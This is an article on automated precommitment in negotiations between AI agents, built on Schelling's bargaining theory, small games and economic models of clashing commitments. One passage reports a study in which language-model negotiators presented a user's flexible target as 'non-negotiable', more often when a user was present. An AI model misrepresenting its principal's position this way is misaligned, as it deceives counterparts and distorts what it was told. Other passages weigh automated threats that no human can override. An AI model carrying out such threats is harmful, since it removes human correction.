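# Automated precommitment in bargaining between AI agents

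## Bargaining, commitment and how an AI agent can be bound

Automated precommitment is the use of software to fix in advance what a party to a negotiation will do later. A negotiator who visibly cannot back down may get better terms than one who can. This idea is much older than AI and comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It now also applies to AI agents, which are programs that act on someone's behalf with little supervision. Some of them already trade assets worth millions of dollars, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues noted in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025).

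A commitment, or precommitment, is a step that removes some of one's own later options or attaches a penalty to them. An automated commitment is one that software carries out when a set condition is met, without a new decision by the party it binds. The principal is the person or agent with a stake in the outcome, and the delegate is the agent that bargains on the principal's behalf. One of the simplest examples is a shopping agent whose code rejects every price above a limit and can be read by the seller.

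### Why reason alone does not set the price

Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer and the seller would sell it for anything above $16,000. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale, but each extra dollar for one is a dollar less for the other. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) asked where in such a range two sensible people would settle. If both know the limits of the range, then at any price within it, at least one of them would accept a worse price rather than lose the sale, and the other knows this. "There is no resting place," Schelling wrote. Each side concedes or holds out based on what it expects the other to do, and the other's expectations depend in turn on its own.

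More intelligence does not obviously help AI agents coordinate in bargaining. The standard tool for predicting what rational players do is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, from which nobody gains by changing strategy alone. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson (2009) explained that if everybody believed a prediction that was not an equilibrium, the belief would undermine itself, because somebody would do better by departing from the prediction. Myerson's argument gives a single prediction when a game has only one equilibrium, but when there are several, it implies only that the players will reach one of them if they share an expectation about which.

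The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten looked for a rule that would pick one equilibrium in every game from the payoffs alone. Schelling replied that any theorist's rule would enforce itself once everyone accepted it, which makes the choice of rule look much like another convention. In practice, custom, history or a round number often settles which equilibrium people choose. AI agents may lack such a shared reference point. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a plan for research on conflict between AI systems, DiGiovanni warns that even advanced AIs might fail to agree on how to split what they are bargaining over.

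### Three small games

In the demand game, two players each claim a share of 100 without seeing the other's claim. If the claims add up to 100 or less, each gets what it claimed. If they add up to more, both get nothing. With only three possible claims, the payoffs are these (A's first):

| | B claims 40 | B claims 50 | B claims 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claims 40 | 40, 40 | 40, 50 | 40, 60 |
| A claims 50 | 50, 40 | 50, 50 | 0, 0 |
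| A claims 60 | 60, 40 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The three cells where the claims sum to exactly 100 are all equilibria. A player facing a claim of 60 does best to claim 40, however unfair that seems, and a player facing a claim of 40 does best to claim 60. If the players can make finer claims, every way of dividing the 100 is an equilibrium.

Chicken takes its name from two drivers who head straight at each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, gives numbers for a version in which two sides in a crisis either escalate or hold back:

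| | B holds back | B escalates |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A escalates | 1, −1 | −5, −5 |

Escalating is the better choice only if the other side holds back. So there are two equilibria in which one side escalates and the other holds back, and each side prefers the one in which it escalates. In a third equilibrium, each side escalates at random 20% of the time. Escalating and holding back then both yield −0.2 on average, and both sides escalate, causing disaster, 4% of the time.

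That 4% depends on how bad the crash is. In a similar game of Myerson's, two rivals can each claim an asset worth 99, and a fight costs each of them 1. In the random equilibrium, each side claims the asset 99% of the time, so they fight about 98% of the time and on average neither gains anything. The corner cells of the demand table have nearly the same payoff pattern as Chicken, which is why writers on commitment switch freely between the two games.

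In the ultimatum game, a proposer first names a division of 100, and a responder then accepts or refuses it. Refusal leaves both with nothing. A responder who cares only about its own payoff, and who decides only once the offer is made, will take 1 over 0, so the proposer can keep 99. Schelling described this structure, without using the name, in an imagined society where saying "cross my heart" makes any offer absolutely binding. Whoever speaks first becomes the proposer, which turns the demand game into an ultimatum game. A responder can get a larger share by committing early enough. If the proposer knows beforehand that the responder cannot accept less than 50, its best offer is 50.

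The conflict outcome is what both sides get if they reach no agreement and carry out any threats. It is zero for each player in the demand and ultimatum games and −5 for each in Chicken. Threats can make it far worse than simply having no deal. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor system. One demands a 50% share no matter what, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. These are incompatible commitments because the demands add up to more than 100% and neither AI can withdraw.

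### Warnings, threats, promises and credibility

A shop that tells a competitor "if you cut your prices, we will cut ours" may only be warning it of what the shop would do anyway. In Schelling's account, a warning only communicates the speaker's own incentives. A threat in the strict sense concerns an act that the threatener would have no reason to perform, either before the event or after it, such as a costly strike over a few cents an hour. Such a threat is useful only if the threatener never has to carry it out.

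A promise, the friendly counterpart of a threat, is a pledge to provide a benefit if the other side does as one wishes. Slantchev points out that a threat burdens its maker when it fails, whereas a promise does so when it succeeds.

Threats and promises have the same weakness. As Myerson observes, they are valuable because they influence what the other side chooses, and once that choice has been made there is no general reason to follow through. A buyer who promised to pay on delivery, for example, already has the goods when payment is due. Being punishable can therefore be an advantage. Schelling noted that a corporation's legal "right" to be sued is really the power to make a promise, without which nobody would lend to it. A kidnapper may want to release a prisoner who would happily keep quiet afterwards, but the two may find no way to guarantee that silence.

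Threats and promises also differ in who can cancel them. The recipient of a promise can waive it. A threat is useless if its target can cancel it, so a third party, a reputation or a machine has to bind the threatener instead.

A commitment is credible when the other side can see that it would take effect, and therefore believes it. The binding has to be both real and visible. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to guarantee a nuclear launch if an attack incapacitated its leaders, but then hardly mentioned it to outsiders, and a system the enemy doesn't know about can't deter an attack. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, calls this secrecy inexplicable.

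### Kinds of commitment

An unconditional commitment, such as "I claim 60", fixes an action whatever the other side does. A conditional commitment makes the action depend on what the other side does or has committed to. The Prisoner's Dilemma shows the difference most clearly. In Myerson's version, two friendly players get 30 each and two aggressive ones get 20 each, while an aggressive player facing a friendly one gets 50 and leaves the other with 0. A player gets 20 more by being aggressive whatever the other does, so both end up with 20. If one player unconditionally pledges to be friendly, the other still does best by being aggressive, and the first gets 0. If the first player instead pledges to be friendly if and only if the other is, the other gets 30 for being friendly and 20 for being aggressive, which removes the dilemma. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in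 Cooperative AI*, use this case to show why conditional commitments are more powerful, though also much harder to construct.

That pledge combines a promise with a warning, since the player would respond to aggression with aggression anyway. Schelling gave another small game in which the player would carry out neither half of its pledge unless bound, because it has to commit, for each of the opponent's moves, to the opposite of what it would then prefer.

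Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, formally distinguish unconditional from conditional commitments. An unconditional commitment is a subset of the agent's available actions, from which the agent must then choose. A conditional commitment is a function that maps the other agents' commitments to one of the agent's available actions. Those other commitments may also be functions that take this one as an input, so the definition can lead to an infinite regress.

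Commitments also differ in how many parties have to agree. An agent can make a unilateral commitment alone, while a multilateral one takes effect only when several parties consent, as with an ordinary contract. Zhu and colleagues built a multilateral version for learning agents, in which each agent proposes an action for itself, sees the others' proposals, and then accepts or rejects the joint plan. The plan is binding only if every agent accepts it, and otherwise they all act freely. This prevents any agent from being bound to a commitment that conflicts with another's.

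Unilateral conditional commitments can amount to a multilateral commitment if enough parties make them. Dafoe and colleagues cite the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, under which individual US states pledge their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states do the same.

A commitment can be hard, removing the option to break it, or soft, attaching a penalty that must be large enough to deter the agent from breaking it. Suppose an agent in the demand game will forfeit a deposit of 30 if it accepts less than 60. If its opponent holds out for 60, the agent still does better by taking 40 and losing the deposit, for a net gain of 10, than by walking away with nothing, so it is not really committed. With a deposit of 60, accepting any share below 60 would leave it worse off than walking away.

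### Binding an AI agent

There are four main ways to bind an AI agent:

- The principal can give it fixed code or instructions that nobody is able to change before the talks end, much as Schelling's human negotiators carried orders they had no power to alter.
- The agent can hand the bargaining to a successor or subagent whose orders outsiders can audit; DiGiovanni imagines an AI that locks its successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource.
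- It can place a deposit in a self-executing contract, a program that pays the money away if the agent breaks its word. Sun, Crapis and colleagues, in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, report that cryptographic devices for making commitments are already in use, with significant money at stake.
- It can change its own goals, so that it comes to want what it has committed to do. DiGiovanni counts such changes as commitments, including a change in the agent's rules for making decisions.

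Leskelä surveyed a similar range of mechanisms and found potentially serious drawbacks in every one. Whether outsiders could verify these mechanisms is a separate and difficult question.

Automated commitments do not need AI. Slantchev mentions that many countries have procedures that automatically impose import tariffs when a trading partner subsidizes its exports. But software can add several things to a human promise, including speed. Hammond and colleagues note that competition forces automated trading agents to act much faster than the people overseeing them, and in the "flash crash" of May 2010, a day of frantic algorithmic trading, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. An agent that binds itself at that pace may be committed before its counterpart's owner knows that a negotiation has begun.

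Exactness matters because vague threats are weak. In 1950 the American agency running the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. It had not fixed the base amounts, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had rewarded or punished anyone. Schelling reports that the plan lacked plausibility as a result. Code can specify the trigger and the response in full, and the other side may be able to inspect it, which it cannot do with a human negotiator's resolve. Inspecting code works best for simple mechanisms. Leskelä thinks an agent built on a large neural network could be as opaque as a human brain, and devices simple enough to read may be too crude to express a complicated deal.

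Finally, software can carry out a threat that a person might abandon. Schelling observed that when a threat fails, both sides would like to undo it, because carrying it out now hurts them both and deters nothing. The target can foresee this and discount the threat. A machine that executes its rule regardless takes away that reason to discount it. Hammond and colleagues conclude that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand the decision to AI. Doing so also removes the chance to correct a mistake, and Slantchev warns that any alarm sensitive enough to detect a real attack will sometimes react to an innocent event.

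Writers disagree about how automated precommitment will affect bargaining between AI agents. Some think the agent that binds itself first wins the bargain. Others expect several agents to try this at once and make incompatible commitments, leaving everyone worse off. Some hold that a well-designed agent can refuse to give in to threats, which would make threatening it pointless, and others that agents able to read each other's conditional commitments can use them to cooperate. Much of the dispute depends on whether the other side learns of a commitment in time, whether it then gives way, and whether anyone can check that an AI agent is bound.

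## The case that binding oneself wins the bargain

Schelling argues that having more money, options or skill can be a handicap when two sides are dividing a fixed gain, though most people expect these to win a better price. A negotiator who is able to concede gives the other side a reason to wait for the concession. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a 1993 recollection, Schelling traces the idea to graduate school, after which five years of Marshall Plan and military negotiations gave him more examples.

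### The bet on the house

The buyer in the house sale would pay up to $20,000 but wants the seller to believe the limit is $16,000. Saying so achieves little if the seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer. Since a true claim is easier to prove than a false one, Schelling suggested making the claim true. If the buyer likes the house because it is close to work, moving the business elsewhere would cut the house's value to $16,000. That would convince the seller, but it would leave the buyer no better off than paying the full price.

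A bet works better. The buyer signs an enforceable agreement with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Even at $16,001, the buyer would then pay a total of $21,001 for a house worth $20,000. A seller who sees the agreement knows that no higher offer will come, and can take $16,000 or keep the house. If the seller accepts, the buyer gets the whole $4,000 that was in dispute and forfeits nothing.

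Like the deposit in the demand game, the forfeit has to be larger than anything the buyer could gain by giving in, which here is almost $4,000. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), which reprints the essay, describes a game in which one player needs a penalty of at least 3 to make a threat believable and the other needs at least 4. If the only penalty available is between 3 and 4, the first player wins because the second cannot impose a large enough penalty on itself.

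Unlike a bluff, which works worse the more the other side knows, the bet works best on a seller who completely understands the buyer's position. AI agents may well be better informed, but that would not protect them against it.

### First firm offer wins

Bets with third parties are clumsy, and Schelling's "cross my heart" society does away with them. There the buyer says "$16,000, cross my heart" and wins, unless the seller has already shouted "$19,000, cross my heart". In that case the buyer pays $19,000, because a gain of $1,000 is better than nothing. The two outcomes are $3,000 apart, and the only difference between them is who spoke first. (If the two bargain by post, their letters can cross and bind them to incompatible prices.)

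Now suppose that only some people belong to the cult whose members can bind themselves this way, and that everyone knows who they are. When a member says "$16,000", that price is final, but a non-member who says "$19,000" is just haggling. The ability to commit is therefore itself an asset, and some people can have much more of it than others.

Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to make such commitments. In 1956, who could commit, and how convincingly, depended mostly on local institutions. Even the bet on the house needs a court to enforce it, and Myerson adds that relying on the state only moves the problem, since something must also commit officials to punishing those who break contracts. Much of the case for automated commitment rests on the hope that software can supply the missing device. A self-executing contract comes fairly close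 to "cross my heart" for any agent that can use one, provided its counterpart can read it.

### The agent who cannot say yes

The buyer can also win without betting anything. Suppose a board of directors has authorized an agent to pay at most $16,000, the board cannot meet again for months, and the seller knows this. The seller cannot get a higher price by pleading with the agent, who has no authority to agree to one. In another of Schelling's examples, the principal sends a messenger so far away that new instructions could not arrive in time.

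A negotiator working within limits set by a board is the closest precedent for an AI delegate. Liang and Xu (2026) note in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* that commercial procurement systems already give their agents permissible ranges and fallback rules. Such a range gives a firm leverage only if the supplier can see it and believes that nobody will widen it. The supplier has little reason to believe this if the firm can edit the agent's prompt in seconds, just as a board still in session could change its negotiator's limits.

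Schelling described a second way to use an agent, which is to pick one that wants something different from its principal. A private motorist who threatens to sue over a dented car is not very convincing. An insurance company is, because it has a reputation to protect in later claims. The 1980 book has a game that shows the gain in numbers. An opponent moves first, choosing between a modest move and a greedy one, and the principal then replies softly or harshly:

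| | Opponent is modest | Opponent is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh reply | 5, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Soft reply | 0, 4 | 1, 5 |

A principal who chooses its own reply will answer greed softly, because a soft reply earns it 1 and a harsh one 0. The opponent foresees this, is greedy and gets 5. Suppose the principal instead hands the reply over irreversibly to a delegate. If the opponent is modest, the delegate earns 2 for a harsh reply and 1 for a soft one. If the opponent is greedy, it earns 1 for a harsh reply and 0 for a soft one. The delegate therefore always replies harshly. The opponent now gets 2 from greed and 3 from modesty, so it is modest. The principal receives 5, pays the delegate 2 and keeps 3, three times what it would have earned by choosing its own reply.

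Liang and Xu tested something similar in 9,840 negotiations between language models over supply contracts. In the prompt, they told each agent how much value it lost with every round of delay. A principal could set this "patience" differently from its own actual loss from delay, and both agents knew the setting. Patience had by far the strongest influence on how the agents split the gains, accounting for 90% of the variation that the experiment's design explained.

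But the toughest setting was not always the best. When delay reduced the principal's payoff only slightly, all nine models did best on average as sellers when they had their principal's true patience. Five of the nine did better as buyers when their prompts made them less patient than the principal. When delay reduced the payoff more, seven of the nine models gained from extra patience as sellers. The result supports the claim that a principal can profit from a delegate with different incentives, but it is little evidence of whether an opponent would believe the delegate had those incentives, because the experimenters announced the settings to both sides.

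People also bargain differently when they have to fix their choices in advance. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which people acted more fairly in bargaining games when a programmed agent played for them, probably because they could not change course impulsively during the game. Other work in the review links delegation to selfishness and cheating, so people may also use a binding delegate to make unreasonable demands.

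### Leaving the last clear chance to the other side

The bet, the oath and the powerless agent all leave the final decision to the other party. Schelling described this with a term from accident law, the "last clear chance". When two parties are heading for a collision, the last clear chance belongs to the one who can still prevent it after the other no longer can. A driver who is visibly going too fast to stop has given that chance to the other driver, who must now yield. Congress does the same to a president when it attaches an unwelcome clause to a necessary bill at the end of a session, leaving the president to choose between signing the bill and losing it.

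The chance to bind oneself can pass between the two sides several times. In 1957 striking Japanese railway workers sat down on the tracks at more than 300 stations, which left each train's engineer to choose between stopping and killing them. Schelling worked out a reply in which the engineer sets the throttle to a crawl, conspicuously climbs down, walks through the station and gets back on when the train catches up. Once he has climbed down, only the strikers can prevent a disaster. They could forestall this by locking themselves to the tracks and throwing away the key, but only if they convince the engineer that they have done so before he leaves the cab. If he finds out afterwards, the lock can no longer influence his decision and everyone is worse off.

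A program with no branch for conceding can never back down to save a deal, and its owner cannot retake control to concede for it. Only the other side can then keep the deal from failing, by conceding.

### Why a threat nobody wants to carry out can pay

Besides insisting on a price, a party can bind itself to carry out a threat that would hurt both sides. Schelling argues that making the punishment automatic, though it may seem irrational, makes it less likely to happen: "The more certain the contingent fulfillment is, the less likely is actual fulfillment."

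Suppose the target of a threat would lose 10 by complying with the demand and 50 if punished. It should comply if it thinks the chance of punishment is above 20%. If a human threatener is known to relent nine times out of ten, the target's expected loss from defiance is only 5, so it defies the threat, and one time in ten both sides suffer the punishment. If a machine is certain to punish defiance, the target would lose 50 by defying, so it complies and neither side suffers the punishment.

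A threat's success depends on whether the target prefers complying to what it believes will follow if it refuses. Schelling therefore rejected the common view that a threat is plausible only if carrying it out would hurt the target more than the threatener. For example, the owner of a new car can threaten to ram an old one, even though the new car's owner would lose more.

The calculation depends on the target hearing the threat, understanding it and reasoning correctly. Schelling allowed for the chance that a player makes a mistake, and with an automatic threat every mistake leads to punishment. If the threatener gains 10 from compliance and loses 40 by carrying out the threat, it comes out ahead on average only if fewer than one target in five makes a mistake. Mistakes also undermine the argument that no threat is too large, which assumes that the threatener never has to carry out the punishment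 and so loses nothing by making it larger. How often real targets give in to automated threats is an empirical question.

### What gives a commitment its leverage

Four conditions run through these examples, and the tactic fails if any one of them is missing.

The commitment has to be irreversible, or at least too damaging to reverse. Union officials who stir up their members to insist on $2 an hour may find that they can't accept $1.60 without losing their jobs, which makes the $2 demand believable. If they could quietly calm the members down, management would wait for them to do so. *Commitment Tactics* (1999), a chapter of the textbook *Bargaining Theory with Applications*, notes that many real commitments can be reversed, but only with some harm to the party that made them.

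AI negotiators sometimes claim to be bound when they are not. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations between language models and counted how often an agent presented its user's flexible preference as a fixed limit. Agents did this in 2.9% of runs when they had only written instructions and in 17.4% when a simulated user took part. One user had called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side it was "non-negotiable". The tactic was almost uncorrelated with payoffs (the typical correlation was 0.08). This is roughly what Schelling's argument predicts for claims that nothing enforces, although the correlation cannot show what the same agents would have gained from a binding limit that the other side could see.

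The other side also has to see and understand the commitment in time. A secret bet on the house would be as useless as the hidden Dead Hand system, and it would still prevent the buyer from raising the offer. Words are rarely enough, so the committed party has to convey evidence. Schelling notes that a person can mail a signed check but cannot prove over the telephone that a check is signed. Timing matters just as much. The strikers' message about the lock would be useless if it reached the engineer after he had climbed down.

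An opponent may receive a commitment and still not understand it. Schelling doubted that a union could firmly commit itself to an odd figure like $2.07½, since nobody sees why it should stop there, whereas a round number or a principle such as profit sharing gives it a reason to stop. A program can enforce $2.07½ as rigidly as $2.00, which is an advantage over human negotiators as long as the opponent reads the program and doesn't just hear the number.

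The third condition is that the commitment comes first. If the seller is already bound to $19,000, a buyer who then makes the $16,000 bet only guarantees that there will be no sale. Similarly, a threat must come before the act it is meant to prevent. Someone who has already acted, or has irrevocably arranged to act, cannot be deterred, and a threat made at that point can only add to the damage.

Going first seems to help AI agents, partly because they seem to anchor on the first number they see. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had language models negotiate car purchases with ten terms and found that the final agreements followed the first proposed price much more closely than the agents' preferences. In the experiments of Pan and colleagues, more extreme opening offers correlated with higher payoffs, typically at 0.39. No agent had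 committed to anything in either study, so a gain from going first is not necessarily evidence that commitment works.

Finally, the demand has to leave the other side better off than it would be without a deal. A seller who needs at least $16,000 will keep the house if the buyer's bet sets the limit at $15,000. A low limit is especially risky when the buyer doesn't know the seller's minimum. Suppose the minimum is equally likely to be just under $15,000 or just under $17,000. A buyer bound to $15,000 gains $5,000 half the time, or $2,500 on average, while a buyer bound to $17,000 gains $3,000 every time.

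Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, models this condition formally. Two bargainers announce demands, and if the demands clash, each can stick or back down. A bargainer who backs down takes an extra penalty that grows with the amount conceded. Suppose they are dividing 100 points, the second bargainer has claimed 50, each point conceded loses the conceder one further point, and a stalemate is worth nothing. If the first bargainer claims 60 and is sure to stick, the second can concede 10 points and keep 40 − 10 = 30, which is better than stalemate. If the first claims 80, conceding leaves the second with 20 − 30 = −10, so the second sticks too. Any claim above 75 makes conceding worse than stalemate and so commits the second bargainer to sticking.

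Within that limit, the model supports Schelling's argument. A bargainer who would lose more by backing down tends to get a better deal, and in equilibrium nobody incurs that loss. Either the demands are compatible from the start, or both sides hold to them and the bargaining drags on. Bargainers who know each other well enough to avoid pointless delays agree at once.

A threat also needs a promise that the other side will be better off if it complies. Schelling points out that to get spies or conspirators to come forward, police must promise immunity as well as vow to hunt them relentlessly, because without immunity surrendering would gain them nothing. An extortionist who could demand more after the first payment has the same difficulty, so a program that reliably stops after payment may be as important to the threat as one that reliably punishes refusal.

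The argument assumes that the other side will accept a poor deal over no deal, but refuse one that leaves it worse off than no deal. People sometimes refuse a poor deal out of spite, as Schelling conceded about the house seller. Some AI agents make the opposite mistake and accept deals they should refuse. In Liang and Xu's tests, the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-tier models and none for the strongest. Even an excessive demand may succeed against such an agent, so the agent's owner would benefit from an automatic check that rejects any loss-making contract.

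### Defences

The seller can respond to the $5,000 bet by offering the third party a modest sum to cancel it and threatening to sell at $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing. The third party collects only if the buyer pays more than $16,000, and the buyer will not do that while the bet stands. Canceling the bet restores the original bargaining range. This works because the forfeit would only move money from one person to another, a weakness Schelling saw in most contractual commitments. The buyer can guard against it by betting with so many people that reaching them all costs too much, or by dealing with a firm whose business depends on never renegotiating.

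A software agent could try the same buyout whenever a person or company can amend the contract or return the deposit. But if the contract destroys the deposit, there is nobody to pay off. Automation probably weakens this defence more than any other classical one.

An agent can also protect itself from threats by being unreachable, much as a racketeer cannot extort someone who is never home. Software can do this easily by accepting only a price and a quantity, and the restriction may prevent few agreements. When Liang and Xu let their agents exchange only numbers instead of free text, the share of negotiations that ended in agreement fell from 98.9% to 96.4%. A numeric channel keeps out most threats about other matters, but the other side can still send a final price. The threatener also has to know that the channel is closed. If it believes that its message got through, it may commit itself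 anyway and then have to carry out the threat.

A potential victim can also act or commit first. Police officers used to carry numbered traffic tickets that they could not erase, so if an officer wrote down the license number before speaking to the driver, the driver could not bully the officer into dropping the ticket. Some trucks carried signs saying that the driver did not control the alarm and lock, which made it useless to threaten the driver. This defence suits software very well. A company can publicly announce that its agent has no power to make large payments, so that threatening the agent is useless too.

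However, the power to commit can also be a weakness. In one of Schelling's games, a player who can bind itself does worse because the opponent can threaten it into making a commitment. The secret ballot protects voters from such threats because they cannot prove how they voted, so a bully cannot check whether they complied. An AI agent that can prove to anyone what it has done or promised lacks that protection.

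Narrowing the agenda protects a deal from threats over other issues. If two countries are negotiating tariffs on cheese and cars, one may threaten a punitive tariff on something else. The threat fails if the other country's representatives have authority to discuss only cheese and cars. Schelling's more general advice was to give each negotiation to a different agent whose pay depends only on that negotiation. Companies can do this cheaply with software by running one agent per contract and letting none of them accept a loss on one contract in exchange for a gain on another. But the companies would lose useful package deals that a single negotiator could make, such as two firms each taking on one of two shared projects.

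A target can also advance in small steps if the only threatened punishment is a large one. No one wants to start a ruinous fight over a slight encroachment, so each step may go unpunished. When the threat is automated, the target can read the code to see how far it can go. The exact trigger that makes the threat credible also reveals this limit, and an agent that stops one unit short avoids the punishment. A threatener can respond by programming a small punishment for each small step. Schelling thought this kind of threat more believable, because the first few punishments do little damage and show that the rest will follow.

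Most of these defences have to be in place before the threatener commits. Schelling remarked that being out of town when the messenger arrives does no good if the threatener is already committed. An AI agent's owner therefore has to set the payment limits, close the channels and announce both before the agent starts to negotiate.

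## The case that commitments collide and everyone loses

Committing to a position works only if the other side is still free to give way. When Schelling's bargainers send their oaths by post, neither can be sure the other is still free, because an oath binds its author when it is signed but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. If the letters cross, both bargainers are already bound to incompatible terms, and the sale fails even though both wanted it.

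The Center on Long-Term Risk, the research group behind DiGiovanni's agenda, describes the same accident between two AIs. Each can lock a successor agent into demanding 60% of a contested resource, but the other AI can't verify this until later. If both commit before either can verify the other's commitment, the demands add up to 120% and neither successor can lower its own. Either AI might have accepted 40% if it had seen the other's commitment in time.

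Acting faster does not help unless checking speeds up even more. Suppose each AI locks in its demand at a random moment within the same hour, and verifying a lock takes one minute. About 3% of the time, the second AI will lock before it can verify the first one's lock. If the hour shrinks to two minutes and verification still takes one, that figure rises to 75%.

Schelling noticed that a party who cannot receive messages has an advantage in bargaining, because news of a rival's commitment cannot deter it. The rival knows that only its own restraint can prevent a stalemate. An AI agent can easily stop reading its messages, but if both agents do this, each relies on the other's restraint and neither gains anything.

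Schelling also imagined, not very seriously, that drivers might settle the right of way through insurance. The first driver insured against every consequence of a crash would have no reason to brake, and no company would then insure the second, which would prevent a clash. When two AIs lock in their demands privately, no third party is there to stop them from making conflicting commitments.

### How often two agents would collide

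The 60% example is a game of Chicken over a pie of 100. If both AIs wait, they split the pie evenly (A's payoff comes first):

| | B waits | B locks in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| A locks in 60 | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

Compared with waiting, locking in gets an AI 10 more if the other waits and 40 less if the other has locked in too. There are two equilibria in which one AI locks in and the other waits, but two similar agents that cannot see each other's choice may have no way to tell which of them should wait. In the remaining equilibrium, each locks in at random. If B locks in with probability p, A gets 60(1 − p) on average by locking in and 40p + 50(1 − p) by waiting. These are equal when p is 0.2, so each AI locks in 20% of the time and both do so 4% of the time. Each gets 48 on average, slightly less than the 50 it would get if both always waited.

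If the AIs can instead lock in demands of 80, an AI that yields gets 20. Locking in now gains more when the opponent waits and gives up less when the opponent has also locked in. Each AI locks in with probability 0.6, so both do so 36% of the time, and the higher demand lowers each one's average payoff to 32.

A collision might also be much worse than having no deal. If it costs each side 100, as a war might, the results change as follows:

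| Demand | Payoff to each if both lock in | Chance that each locks in | Chance that both do | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| 80 | 0 | 60% | 36% | 32 |
| 60 | −100 | 6.7% | 0.4% | 49.3 |
| 80 | −100 | 20% | 4% | 44 |

In general, each agent locks in with probability (demand − 50) / (50 + damage), where damage is how far a collision pushes each side's payoff below zero. Greater damage makes collisions rarer, and in this model the drop is large enough that the average payoff rises. Schelling similarly argued that the fear of committing at the same time as the other side deters each side from committing.

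An average payoff is little reassurance if a single collision would be a disaster that nobody could undo. The deterrent also works only on agents that know how bad a collision would be. If the two AIs underestimate the damage and each keeps locking in a demand of 60 with probability 0.2, they still collide 4% of the time, and their average payoff is 44 instead of 49.3.

### What makes the economic models disagree

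These figures rest on an assumed chance of locking in. Economists who have modeled commitment in more detail disagree about whether it leads to breakdown. The answer depends largely on whether bargainers know in advance how hard it will be to back down.

In Vincent Crawford's 1982 model, two bargainers announce demands at the same time, and if the demands clash, each chooses whether to hold out or to back down and take a penalty. Each learns its own penalty only after making its demand and never sees the other's. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) reports Crawford's main result that talks can fail, and that when large penalties are unlikely, every equilibrium involves some risk of failure. The risk exists even though commitments rarely hold, because bargainers who will probably face only a small penalty have more reason to make aggressive demands, and occasionally both then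 find the penalty too large to back down.

Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a harsher conclusion in 2008, which Miettinen and Perea (2015) summarize in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*. Aggressive and incompatible attempts to commit may be unavoidable if an attempt reduces a party's payoff only slightly and might fail, if a successful commitment is irreversible, and if the parties can attempt to commit only before talks begin.

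Suppose two bargainers are dividing a pie of 100. They split it evenly if neither has committed, and if only one has, the other accepts whatever is left.

- Nobody pays to commit to 50 or less, because waiting brings at least as much and costs nothing.
- Every remaining demand is above 50, so any two of them clash. If both attempts succeed, a demand of 60 causes the same breakdown as a demand for everything. Moderation protects nobody, so a bargainer who commits at all does best to demand the whole pie.
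- Against an opponent who demands everything, waiting pays only when the opponent's attempt fails. In that case a successful attempt of one's own would have taken the whole pie, so it is better to try.

Both bargainers therefore try to take everything, and more reliable commitment devices leave both worse off. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, they clash with probability q². When attempts work half the time, talks fail 25% of the time and each side averages 37.5, before subtracting the small cost of trying. That average falls to 9.5 when attempts work 90% of the time, because talks then fail 81% of the time.

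If attempts to commit never fail, a bargainer who expects the other to commit has no reason to try, so one side can take everything without a clash. But in another equilibrium, both sides decide at random whether to commit. If an attempt lowers a bargainer's payoff by 1, each side commits 98% of the time, and they clash about 96% of the time.

Bargainers do far better in some other models. In Muthoo (1996), *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, each side can revoke its demand at some cost. The model has a single equilibrium, and a bargainer's share rises with its own marginal cost of revoking. Bargainers know these costs when they make their demands, and they reach an efficient deal. However, the model partly assumes this success. It resolves clashing demands with the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the division with the largest product of the two sides' gains, so bargaining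 cannot end in stalemate.

Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, dropped that rule. If both sides hold out after a clash, they get nothing. They still reach deals, because a bargainer who claims too much would end up giving in. Suppose each conceded point costs one extra point. A bargainer who has claimed 50 will, as before, hold out against a claim of 80. The one claiming 80 would then give in, since that leaves it with 50 − 30 = 20 instead of nothing. It can work this out beforehand, so it does not claim 80. With these costs, neither side can get more than about 67 in equilibrium. If each conceded point costs ten extra points, the limit falls to about 52.

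The models also differ on what determines whether a commitment holds. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, chance determines it. Dutta objects that this makes a bargainer with plenty of room to back down exactly as committed as one with none. The objection is strong for human negotiators, who find it easier to accept a slightly disappointing offer than a humiliating one, but weaker for an AI agent whose code has no branch for conceding. An agent that has put down a deposit is closer to Dutta's bargainers because it can still give in. A designer worried about collisions therefore has a reason to prefer deposits of known size to absolute locks.

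### Bargainers who agree anyway

Dutta's 2023 model is the best economic case against expecting disaster. It allows any number of rounds and assumes that the two bargainers are familiar, meaning that they never settle into a pattern of play when both can see that each would do better under another pattern they would follow in other circumstances. Under that assumption they agree at once, and as the penalty for conceding grows, the possible deals narrow to a single division.

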